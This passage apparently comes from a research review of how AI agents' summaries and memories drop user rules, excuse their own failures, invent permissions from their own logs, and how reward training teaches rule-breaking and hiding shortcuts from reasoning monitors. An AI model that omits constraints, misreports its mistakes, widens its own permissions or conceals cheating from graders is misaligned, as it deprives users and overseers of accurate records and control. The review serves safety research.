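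Wang and colleagues compared two summary prompts. Anthropic's calls for the current state, the next steps and anything learned, while the prompt from Pi, a coding agent, has a section for the user's constraints and preferences. On research histories, GPT-5.4-mini kept 26% of rules with Anthropic's prompt and 98% with Pi's. But on chats, it kept 28% with Anthropic's prompt and 7% with Pi's. Adding an explicit instruction to preserve every user constraint raised the share of rules kept on chats from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b.

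The models that write these summaries can evidently keep many more rules than they do by default, but asking them to is not enough. The ProgramBench summaries lost their rules even though the prompt requested "constraints, or preferences that should persist". This could be because the model learned to leave rules out, or because it overlooked one line in a very long history.

### Loss without an incentive

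Several results suggest that agents leave rules out of summaries because they overlook them or lack space. When Chen cut the limit on a summary from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A writer indifferent to the rules would also drop more of them when space is short, but so would a writer with no learned preference.

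The position of the rule is more informative. In the agent histories, gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt kept 36% of rules in the first user message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last. The rules and the model's training were the same for each position. When Wang and colleagues halved the histories' length, retention rose to 59% for rules at the start but hardly changed for rules at the end. Summaries were about equally long in both cases. A rule's distance from the point where the model starts its summary therefore seems to matter a great deal. Calling the rule "an important constraint" also raised retention, which suggests that the models often miss rules that don't stand out.

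Models also lose track of rules while acting, with no summary involved. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested 12 models in a scripted conversation about a fault in a web application. In the second turn, the model read a file containing three requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At some point between turns 5 and 25, depending on the run, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked the reply against all eight rules.

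Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time. Gamage suggests that an early instruction loses influence as the text after it grows. A requirement may also last longer because the model sees the incident number in its own previous replies, while obeying a prohibition leaves no such reminder. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

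The evidence for a general difference between prohibitions and requirements is thin. Gamage reports results for individual rules from only four models, and most of the decline concerns the ban on bullet points, which are a natural choice for a detailed report. Mistral also began to use forbidden code blocks, but its compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed at 87% or higher. Gemma 4 31B showed almost no decline, and Qwen 3.5 often ignored one of the requirements from the start. All eight rules concern formatting, so models might obey a ban on deleting files for longer.

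Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness with a wider range of rules. They asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between a reply that followed a rule and one that broke it. The model chose the compliant reply about half the time when the rule was not in the history, only 59–71% of the time when the rule was at the start of the full history, and 94–99% of the time when the rule came just after a summary. In a smaller test with six of the rules, the model could write freely and call tools, and the rule had more effect. Compliance was 28% without the rule, 73% with it at the start of the full history and nearly 100% with it at the end.

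A model that gives little weight to an early rule when it acts may well give it little weight when it summarises. Rules would then disappear from summaries without any reward for omitting them. A violation after compaction also doesn't prove that the summary was at fault, because a model with the complete history might have broken the rule too. This problem affects the 100,000-token histories but not Chen's short histories.

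### Indifference, steering and cheating

The overall pattern fits indifference. Chen, Wang and colleagues and Salle and colleagues all suggest that models write summaries to continue the task, and that rules about how to do it get lost because the task can continue without them. ProgramBench suggests that losing these rules may have little effect on scores. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when the researchers made the agents compact more often, although each summary was another chance to lose a rule.

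The same pattern would appear if models had learned from human summaries to focus on goals and progress, or if they overlooked old instructions. None of these studies tested whether summaries kept the rules less often than useful facts that were equally short, old and rarely mentioned. That comparison would help separate these explanations, but even a clear difference would not show that reinforcement learning had taught the model to prefer what is useful.

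Steering has less support. It predicts that a writer will be especially likely to lose rules that hinder success. In Chen's tasks, the forbidden request comes after the summary, so the writer doesn't yet know that the rule will matter. The writer might still have a general habit of leaving out restrictions, but the experiment can't test this because it includes no harmless rules for comparison.

The 15 rules that Wang and colleagues wrote offer a better opportunity to test for steering. One tells the agent not to ask for confirmation before it runs commands, and another tells it to show the user what it is about to do and wait. Both concern the same behaviour, but the first makes a task easier to finish and the second makes it harder. An agent that uses its summaries to steer should keep the permission more often than the restriction. The published results group both under "action" rules,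 but the code and data are public, so anyone could compare the two. A proper test would need many such pairs.

In ProgramBench, an agent writing a summary had little to gain by steering the agent that would work from it. Salle and colleagues took 60 runs in which the agent had broken no rule before its first compaction, and checked what happened between each summary and the next. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had left out and 0.3% of those it had kept, a difference that could easily be chance. Violations were much more common after rules disappeared in Chen's experiment, but there the user went on to ask for what the rule forbade, while nobody asked the ProgramBench agents to go online or copy the original.

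Cheating might also cause the omission rather than result from it. Salle and colleagues report that cheating in their runs began before the first compaction, and they suggest that an agent already doing something forbidden "may also have little incentive to restate the rule". This could happen in at least two ways. An agent that has downloaded the original source code may describe its plan to build on that code and omit the rule against doing so because it no longer fits the plan. Or the agent may omit the rule so that it doesn't later read it and discard the copied code, which would be steering with the same model as writer and reader. Writing for the scorer is less plausible here, because the model that judged cheating received the original task prompt and so had the rules regardless of what the summary left out.

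The paper's appendix shows that mainly one model, Claude Opus 4.6, broke rules before any compaction. It did so in 10 of its 12 cheating runs on the two main tasks, usually within about the first 30 of some 1,400 steps. GPT-5.4 did so in only one of its 11 cheating runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of its 10. Those two models still lost far more rules than Opus did, so prior cheating can't explain most of their losses.

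The 60 runs without early cheating support the same conclusion. Their 1,660 summaries omitted 79% of the rules they should have contained. The agents broke a rule only 26 times in the intervals that followed, so rules usually disappeared without any cheating nearby. Cheating may still have affected what Opus wrote. To test this, one could take the history of a run in which Opus cheated, replace the forbidden steps with legitimate ones, and have Opus summarise both versions. If summaries of the clean version kept the rule more often, the cheating would have contributed to the omission.

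## Experiments on how agents record mistakes, corrections and permissions

An agent that leaves a user's rule out of a summary may simply have overlooked it. Its records of its own mistakes, users' corrections and its permissions are a better place to look for bias, because an inaccurate record can make the agent look better or leave it freer to act.

Suppose that in the migration example, the writer misdescribes the table the agent overwrote on Tuesday. This could be undirected error, in which case the writer's errors make the agent look worse about as often as better. It could be a self-favouring bias, where the errors tend to make the agent look less at fault or widen its permissions. Such a bias need not come from reward, since models learn from text in which people make excuses for themselves. Or it could be a reward-learned bias, acquired because flattering records scored higher in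 training.

Experimenters can separate bias from random error by keeping the event the same, changing only who was responsible, and counting errors in both directions. Nearly all the experiments so far test models that are already trained and don't compare different training rewards, so they can show at most that the errors are biased, not that reward caused the bias.

### Blame for a failure

Actor-observer asymmetry is psychologists' term for people's tendency to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six models for it in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, using 200 invented records of ambiguous failures. In half of the records, an agent disappointed a user, and either the agent's work or the user's vague request could be to blame. In the other half, one agent planned a task and another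 carried it out.

Each model judged every record twice. One system prompt gave it the role of the agent reflecting on its own work, and the other gave it the role of an outside auditor. Each time, it had to blame either the agent or something external. The table shows the percentage of records on which the two verdicts differed.

| Model | User and agent: easier on itself | User and agent: harder on itself | Two agents: easier on itself | Two agents: harder on itself |
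|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

In 258 of the 1,200 pairs of verdicts, the verdict was more lenient toward the agent when the model spoke as the agent, and in only 45 was it harsher. Random error would have made the two counts about equal.

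However, the failures had no correct explanation, so the gap could come from harsh auditors as much as from lenient agents. In the records with a user, models speaking as the agent still blamed the agent in 55–95% of cases, and GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94%. A strongly self-serving model would have blamed the user more often.

In that experiment, the models only played the part of an agent that had failed. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions, and in most of the tests the models had really taken those actions. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model rated the same action in the conversation where it had produced it, either within the same reply or in the next one.

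In one test, models rated software patches. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous reply, and 0.89 when it was in the same reply. Ratings rose mostly for the faulty patches. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but 0 when it had itself just leaked the document. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

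Telling a model that it had written a patch changed average ratings only slightly, by at most about half a point out of ten. The bias was also much weaker, and often absent, when the researchers placed another model's action in the rater's own turn. Khullar and colleagues conclude that generating an action acts like a commitment that influences later judgment.

This matters for compaction, although the experiments did not cover it. A model that summarises at the end of its own conversation is in much the same position as the lenient raters, whereas a separate summariser that receives the transcript as a document is closer to the baseline. One could have the same model summarise the same history both ways and compare how it describes its failures. If the summary written from the document were more candid, that would be evidence of a self-favouring bias in memory. It would not show where the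 bias came from, because a commitment effect could produce it even in a model that was never rewarded for flattering itself.

### Lessons from failure

In a method called Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes a short diagnosis, or reflection, and reads it before the next attempt, while its weights stay the same. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) analysed reflections by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, on 134 simulated household tasks. The agent needed at least one reflection on 50 of them. On 16 of those 50 tasks, at least half of the later reflections nearly copied earlier ones.

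None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks mentioned the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although it saw the correct instruction before every attempt. When the researchers erased the notes, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, whereas it had needed seven and eight attempts with the notes. It still did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so bad memory was not its only problem.

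These are false accounts of failure, but they don't excuse the agent, and following them led it to fail again. Dixit and colleagues attribute them to a lack of information. The agent learned only that it had failed, so it had to guess why. When a program listed the actions that had not worked, 86% of reflections named the right object. GPT-4o mini named it every time without that help, so this error may be rare in current models.

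Current models can still draw the wrong lesson from bad luck. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 models in 256 invented settings, each with a recurring task and two tools. In a log of hundreds of runs, one tool was clearly more reliable. The model read a scripted run in which an agent chose one of the tools and succeeded or failed by chance. The model then wrote a lesson for later use. A new session of the same model received the log, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

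After the better tool had failed by chance, a new session given the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it was given an irrelevant note instead. After the worse tool had succeeded by luck, the corresponding rates were 0.4% and 0.3%, so those lessons did almost no harm. These rates are averages, and the models differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time after a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

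Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. Most of the effect came from the half of the settings where the log had no information on whether one failure made another more likely, so a careful reader might suspect that the tool had just broken. The effect was much smaller, but still present, when the log included an explicit statement that failures were independent.

These lessons showed nearly the opposite of a self-serving bias, which is the tendency to blame failures on bad luck and attribute successes to good judgment. Many lessons led the reader to abandon a sound choice after a failure, even though bad luck was both the correct explanation and the flattering one. Lucky successes, which a self-serving writer would have taken credit for, hardly affected later choices.

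The writing instructions seem to have contributed. After a failure, the standard prompt asked for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", which presupposes that something needs fixing. Using the same prompt for both outcomes and letting the writer say that nothing needed to change reduced the 11.6% to 3.1%, while adding a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time reduced it to 7.5%. Nakayashiki assigned the outcomes and held the decision fixed, so the experiment can show the direction in which a chance outcome shifts the lesson. But because the models come from different developers, it can't show whether training on reward produced the differences between them.

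An agent may also leave no note of a mistake because it writes almost no notes. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, a 2026 study of coding agents, unprompted agents saved at most one memory in each of five runs, although their instruction files mentioned memory 32 times. A test for selective omission therefore has to check whether agents record their successes more often than their mistakes.

### Taking back a false claim

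An agent that accepts a user's false claim may store it. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 1,600 tasks on 16 models with two programs for personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In the first chat, the user made a dubious claim, for example that throwing belongings away is never the right way to deal with clutter. The researchers then wiped the conversation but kept the agent's notes, and in a new chat they asked three neutral questions whose answers the claim could affect.

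Agents saved the claim in about 48% of runs with Hermes-Agent and 32% with OpenClaw. Rates ranged from 10% for GPT-6 Sol with OpenClaw to 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Hermes-Agent. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs that had saved it and 35.6% of runs that had not. The agents chose what to save, so part of this gap may arise because convincing claims were more likely to be both saved and used. Among runs of the same task, the gap was still 28 percentage points.

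In 38.8% of runs, the agent's notes gave the claim more authority than the user had, for instance by recording an opinion as a settled preference or a procedure. In 25%, the notes omitted that the claim came from the user.

Mao and colleagues tested ways to reduce reliance on the stored claim in one model, MiniMax-M3. With Hermes-Agent, reliance fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation, and to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note. Results with OpenClaw were nearly the same. Taking the claim back probably had little effect because the new chat contains the note but not the conversation in which the user changed their mind. A retraction then helps only if the agent updates the note without being asked.

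Both effects look small because this model saved the claim in only about 23% of runs and relied on it about 30% of the time even without saving anything. Editing removed roughly all of the extra reliance. Yet about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two turns of editing, perhaps because the agents qualified them instead of deleting them.

These errors tend to favour the user's opinion, not the agent's conduct. Training on users' approval could have taught models to record what users want to hear, which would be a different kind of reward-learned bias, but the experiment can't test that. The newest models saved fewer claims than their predecessors, but the models differ in too many ways to tell whether the reward caused the change.

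### Whether valid corrections last

Memory products seem to retain a plain correction made in the same conversation. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, which turn conversations into stored facts. In each session, an early remark said that a colleague, Alice, had been promoted to administrator, and a later one said that she had lost that access. Both products stored the lower level of access, and an agent that relied on their memories granted none of 16 requests improperly. The test used only four short sessions, so it shows that the products can handle an easy correction but doesn't establish how reliably they do so.

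Agents have more trouble when facts keep changing over a long conversation. *Supersede* (2026) reports that agents with limited memory often fail to keep facts up to date, and that neither a larger model nor a larger memory solves the problem. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Training a small model on the task nearly doubled its accuracy on new examples, so a model can learn to preserve corrections when it is trained on a task that requires them.

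An update can also succeed for one fact and fail for another. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory recorded that the agent was in a bathroom and that a metal pot held an unknown substance. The agent then saw that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. The update corrected the room but not the pot, and the error about the room later returned. Neither error helped the agent or made it look better, as one would expect if the errors were undirected.

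Even if a correction stays in memory, the agent may not act on it. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with old, found that models can recognise that a memory is outdated and still not act on the new information. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured the same gap using real corrections from 32 long transcripts of coding agents. They gave six models 19 new tasks to which earlier corrections applied, such as a user's demand that the agent clean up temporary files.

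Without access to the corrections, the models followed 31.6% of those that applied. They followed 42.5% when mem0 retrieved related memories, and only 55% when all the corrections were written as rules in the context window. Adding checks that ran during the task raised this to 70.1%. The models thus often failed to follow corrections that were in their context. In some cases the agent recognised the user's preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task. A repeated mistake is therefore weak evidence that the memory writer dropped the correction.

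### Permissions the agent writes for itself

A memory writer can widen a permission by recording a tentative remark as certain. Kwon also ran the sessions about Alice without the later correction, as if Alice had lost her access in a conversation that the memory product never received. Both products stored the original tentative remark as fact. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

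Losing the hedge matters because models respond to hedges. When Kwon put the false claim into the prompt as a flat statement, five models wrongly granted 81% of requests. Adding the word "probably" reduced the rate to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model. When the prompt included a statement that nobody had verified the claim, the rate was at most 1%.

The products may drop hedges in general rather than favour permission. The remark concerned extra access, so recording it as more certain gave Alice more access. If the products also recorded "I think Alice has lost her access" as plain fact, the agent would become stricter. An experiment with both kinds of remark could distinguish a general loss of hedging from a preference for permissive records.

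Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, counted both the requests that an agent's memory wrongly permitted and those it wrongly forbade. Seven models maintained a memory of who could do what in invented histories about purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. Two other models then received requests in matched pairs, one permitted and one forbidden, and acted on the memory alone. When the memory wrongly permitted a request, these two models carried it out in 99% of trials. After the researchers replaced the faulty memory with a correct one, the models carried out the forbidden request in one of 390 trials.

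When writers kept structured records and updated them step by step, readers on average carried out 27.7% of forbidden requests and failed to carry out 5.5% of permitted ones. The histories encouraged errors towards permission, because colleagues and automated systems kept repeating old permissions after an approver had narrowed them. In generated purchasing histories without such messages, memory wrongly permitted only 0.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 17.5% when two such messages followed the change. With free-text memory in the purchasing tasks, readers carried out 16.5% of forbidden requests and failed to carry out a similar share of permitted ones, 16.8%.

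The researchers then added the agent's own actions to the history. After each request, a log line recorded what the reader had done, and the writer updated the memory before the next request. In a control condition, the writer received equally frequent notices with no content. After three rounds, writers had created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in the control. In one case, the reader had referred an unauthorised $5,700 coffee order to a human. The writer read the log of that referral and recorded an active permission for exactly that order.

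The invented approvals for actions that a rule would have blocked have a simpler explanation than steering, although the earlier incentive analysis treated such approvals as the best evidence of it. The log covered every request, so a writer that mistook any logged request for a permission would sometimes authorise a forbidden action without aiming to. The judging models that Cerruti and colleagues used to classify the errors labelled nearly all of them as misreadings of a referral, a refusal or an order.

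The consequences also fit misreading better than self-interest. Compared with the control, forbidden actions rose by 2.7 percentage points, while permitted actions fell by 14.3. In the cybersecurity tasks, the final memories held 4.4 genuine permissions on average, compared with 5.8 in the control. A writer trying to gain freedom for the agent would have little reason to lose permissions the agent already had. When the researchers told writers to record only what an authorised approver had granted, the self-cited records fell by 91%, but most of the drop in permitted actions remained.

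A sharper test would compare how often writers turn a log line into a permission for forbidden requests and for requests that were already allowed. The rate should be higher for forbidden requests only if the writers are steering the readers. The benchmark is public, so others could run this comparison. The comparison still could not show that reward had taught the writers anything, because the experiment neither trained them nor rewarded them for what the readers did.

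### What happens to blame under different rewards

One study does compare rewards. Li, Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to explain failures whose causes the researchers already knew. The tasks were questions about financial reports and database queries. The cause was external if an earlier step had failed to retrieve the necessary evidence, and it was the model's reasoning if the evidence was there but the answer was wrong. The model first learned from worked examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for using the right format, identifying the right cause and giving the right answer.

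The researchers also tested versions with parts of this training left out. The table shows how often each version blamed outside causes when speaking as the agent but blamed the agent when speaking as a reviewer.

| Training | Financial questions | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 12.4% | 10.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with the full reward | 5.4% | 10.2% |
| No reward for blaming the right cause | 16.8% | 27.2% |
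| No reward for the right answer | 15.9% | 22.8% |

The third row resembles a bias learned from reward. When the model was rewarded for format and answers but not for honest blame, it made excuses more often than before reinforcement learning. But excuses rose almost as much when it was rewarded for honest blame and not for answers, so a reward for task success can't be the whole explanation. Some of the differences may also be due to chance variation between training runs, which the paper doesn't estimate. And the worked examples deliberately began from a "defensive" or a "critical" role, so the model had practised making excuses before it received any reward.

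The comparison shows that changing the reward can change how a model divides blame between itself and its circumstances. None of these rewards gave the model credit for making excuses, but a grader that reads only the agent's own notes might.

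## Training experiments outside memory: unrewarded rules and punished admissions

Researchers have studied what such a grader can teach a model when it grades the reasoning the model writes before acting, and whether rewarding success teaches agents to break rules that the reward ignores. The argument about memory assumes that training can have both effects. The agents in these experiments don't manage a memory, so the results are evidence about the learning process and only indirectly about what an agent would store.

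### Rules that the reward ignores

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on tasks where breaking a stated rule earns more reward. In one task, the agent completes a batch of computing jobs using its own capacity and calls to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of calls, but the service keeps accepting them past the limit, and the extra calls get more real work done. Shen kept only tasks in which the agent could reach the goal without breaking the rule, but some violation earned more reward than any compliant attempt could.

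Shen trained one copy of the model with GRPO on the task reward alone. For another copy, Shen subtracted 1 from the reward of any attempt that broke a rule at any point. The table gives results for 48 attempts per model at the computing task with a restricted allowance.

| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke a rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
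| Attempts that broke a rule and out-earned every compliant strategy | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Attempts that finished without breaking a rule | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Average work done, out of 1 | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

All three models met the minimum goal in every attempt, so the model trained on task reward broke the rule to get more done than the goal required. When the instructions granted a larger allowance, the penalised model used it in 94% of attempts, so it hadn't just learned to avoid the outside service.

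Shen also reports that, after training, the model broke rules on nine tasks where it had shown no violations before. This is weaker evidence that training creates rule-breaking where none existed. Shen selected these tasks because the untrained model had no violations on them, but it had attempted each only about four times, so its true violation rate may not have been zero.

The model learned to break rules even when only a quarter of its training tasks rewarded a violation. After some training on this mixture, it made profitable violations in 18.8% of restricted attempts at the computing task, compared with 81.3% after the same amount of training only on tasks that rewarded violations. With more training on the mixture, the rate reached 97.9%. This result fits the earlier calculation, in which rarity slows learning without changing its direction, but it doesn't show what happens when only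 one task in fifty contains such a rule.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) studied rules that have little bearing on success, such as checking a precondition before acting, reading a file before changing it, and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on simulated system administration and customer service tasks. Models rewarded only for the outcome solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. When training also deducted reward for each violation, applying the deduction to the words of the offending action, nearly all episodes were free of violations and success stayed high.

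They repeated the comparison on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, with rules against destructive commands such as deleting a directory tree. Over five training runs for each reward, Qwen3-4B committed 3.71 violations per episode after outcome-only training and 0.66 after training with the penalty. The penalised agent also issued about three times as many productive commands, so it wasn't avoiding violations by doing nothing. The two versions solved only 12% and 10% of the tasks, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that often succeeds and would have to give up some of that success to obey.

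Outcome reward doesn't appear to have taught the models in Li and Shi's experiment to break rules. The share of clean episodes appears to have been near zero when training began, and it stayed there under outcome-only training, as we would expect from indifference to the rules. In Shen's experiment, following the rules reduced reward, and obedience got much worse. Besides the penalty, Li and Shi's full method on the simulated tasks gave credit for following each rule and started from a few demonstrations of compliance. Without those additions, the penalty didn't reliably produce agents that both succeeded and obeyed.

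Other results suggest that reinforcement learning often has a weaker effect on this sort of behaviour. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. A Google DeepMind team reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, not from reinforcement learning.

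The difference may lie in how hard the forbidden act is to find. An agent has to discover an exploit in a testing program, whereas an extra call to a service only repeats something it does routinely. Leaving a line out of a summary is at least as easy as making an extra call, so Shen's tasks are probably the better guide to omission.

### Harm that the average hides

An agent can learn to cause harm even when its reward includes a deduction for it. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on harmless requests where acting at once is usually safe. Their benchmark, SafeTask, has 1,295 tasks from 64 areas of business. About 12% of episodes contain a hidden hazard that the agent can discover by checking first. An agent that acts without checking in those episodes usually does irreversible damage and loses reward. However, each check also reduces the reward slightly.

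The table shows the percentage of hazardous episodes that ended in harm.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, negative rewards × 8 | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 99.7 | 94.3 | 66.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 | 99.0 | 95.9 | 56.9 |

The untrained models were already so careless on SafeTask that they had little room to get worse. The effect of GRPO is clearer on CAPE-Bench, where the agent can check whether an action is forbidden in exchange for a small penalty. The violation rate in risky episodes rose from 31% to 86% for Qwen, from 34% to 86% for OLMo and from 51% to 99% for Gemma.

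GRPO was in a sense working as designed, because episodes in which the agent acted at once earned more reward on average than episodes in which it checked, even after counting the damage. Dong and colleagues argue that a user who cares about rare disasters wouldn't accept them in exchange for a higher average reward.

A larger penalty should reverse the comparison, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of the increase. If one attempt in a group of eight causes harm and the other seven earn equal rewards, the harmful attempt has an advantage of −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. In groups with no hazard, the division also magnifies the small deduction for checking, as it did the storage deduction in the inbox example.

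Tail-aware post-training (TAP) gives much more weight to the lowest-scoring attempts in each group. It reduced harm below the untrained level for all three models on both benchmarks, although OLMo still caused harm in four out of five hazardous episodes on SafeTask. The models are all small, and the researchers chose how rare the hazards were and how large the penalty for checking was.

Storing a rule is somewhat like checking for a hazard, because it may take up space in every task and help only in the few where breaking the rule would do damage. If that damage is rare, a success test that catches wrongful deletions may not protect the rule. Shen's penalty worked under ordinary GRPO, probably because violations were common from the start, so training could often compare attempts with and without them.

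### When the rule has to pass through memory

In Shen's tasks, the agent could read the rule and broke it anyway. A co-trained reader that had learned to ignore its memory would behave the same way. The experiment is good evidence that training on task reward can produce such a reader, but much weaker evidence about the writer.

It even suggests that the writer's incentive could shrink, since the writer gains less by omitting a rule that the reader is already likely to disobey. If obedience in the inbox example fell from 72.9% to 25.0%, as it did in Shen's model, the gain from omitting the rule would fall from about 0.24 to just under 0.10.

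If the reader is frozen and obedient, the writer would face the same kind of reward gap. Shen's result would carry over if a fair share of the training tasks contained rules that lower success, the reader could learn of those rules only from memory, and the writer sometimes left them out. The third condition is almost certainly true, given how many rules ordinary summaries lose. The first is doubtful, because the published memory-training tasks don't appear to contain such rules. Learning might also be slower, since an extra call raises the agent's own output directly, while an omission raises reward only through what the reader does later.

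Li and Shi's result requires only a reward that does not depend on the rule, which is true of most of the memory systems examined earlier. But it predicts only that if a writer starts out losing many rules, outcome reward would leave retention poor without making it worse. Dong and colleagues' result would apply where storing a rule regularly lowers the reward, as in systems that penalise length, and breaking the rule rarely does.

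One of Shen's tests is closer to the problem of outdated records. Models that had trained only on resource limits had to release a finished product while its owner changed the validation rules and approvals. In one pair of runs, both models did the work correctly. The model trained on task reward then published using an approval that the owner had replaced, while the penalised model obtained a new one. On 32 tasks with changing evidence requirements, the penalised model finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on task reward.

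A writer that learned the same care might be more likely to update a stored permission after the user withdrew it. But the test compares two trained models, so although it shows that practice at obeying some rules can carry over to others, it doesn't show that task reward made the unpenalised model careless about old approvals. The models also saw the owner's changes as they happened, so they didn't have to rely on a note.

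### Penalties that teach silence

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detailed figures in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

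During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scorer no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

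The 61% refers to how often the words appeared, so it overstates the fall in acknowledged shortcuts. If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects a similar rise in shortcuts, unacknowledged shortcuts became about four times as common, while acknowledged ones fell by about a tenth. The model still acknowledged most of its shortcuts when training ended.

An invented example shows why a penalty for cheating can have this effect. Suppose a shortcut succeeds 90% of the time and honest work 50%, and the scorer deducts 0.5 for each shortcut it detects. It detects 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions and 30% of those it doesn't. On average, an open shortcut then earns 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45, honest work earns 0.50, and a silent shortcut earns 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. The penalty lowers the reward for open cheating below that for honest work, but silent cheating still earns the most.

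Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately demonstrated the problem in March 2025. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it when another model detected an intention to cheat in its reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but hid its intention.

But a scorer's access to the reasoning doesn't always have a visible effect. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning of several of its models during training. It found no clear loss of openness, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expected that enough pressure of this kind would do damage. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (CoT is chain of thought, the written reasoning), a reviewer for the safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed, and thought the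 investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is that training could remove rare admissions while every general measure of openness stayed the same. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. In the reviewer's hypothetical case, the model mentions a harmful goal in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader penalizes only those.

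In Google's accident, the penalty was for shortcuts, so mentioning one was likely to reduce the reward. In OpenAI's, the graders could see the reasoning, but this made no measurable difference to their scores. A grader that reads an agent's notes may therefore do little harm if it seldom lowers the score for what the agent admits in them.

A model trained not to mention something in scored text may also stop mentioning it in text that nobody scores. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a 2025 research note, tested this by penalising a model for using the word "detector" in its answer but not in its reasoning. As the title indicates, training on the output can make the reasoning less open. One likely cause is that the same weights produce both texts. Another is that the answer follows from the reasoning, so a model that doesn't mention something while reasoning is less likely to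 mention it in the answer.

### From reasoning to notes

If the scorer reads a stored note, an admission in it can lower the score, just as it can in written reasoning. But the note also has a later reader, who may have no other way to learn what happened and may fail if the note leaves it out.

Let g be the reward lost when the reader isn't told about a shortcut, with the other numbers from the example unchanged. An unreported shortcut now earns 0.75 − g, so honest work earns more once g exceeds 0.25. After a mistake has happened, the writer can no longer choose honest work, only whether to mention the mistake. Leaving it out reduces the expected penalty by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.30, so omission earns more reward whenever the note would be worth less than 0.30 to the reader.

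Some admissions help the next reader more than others. A note that an approach has failed is useful, but once the agent in the migration example has restored the overwritten table, a note that it was overwritten is almost useless to that reader, although the user may still want to know.

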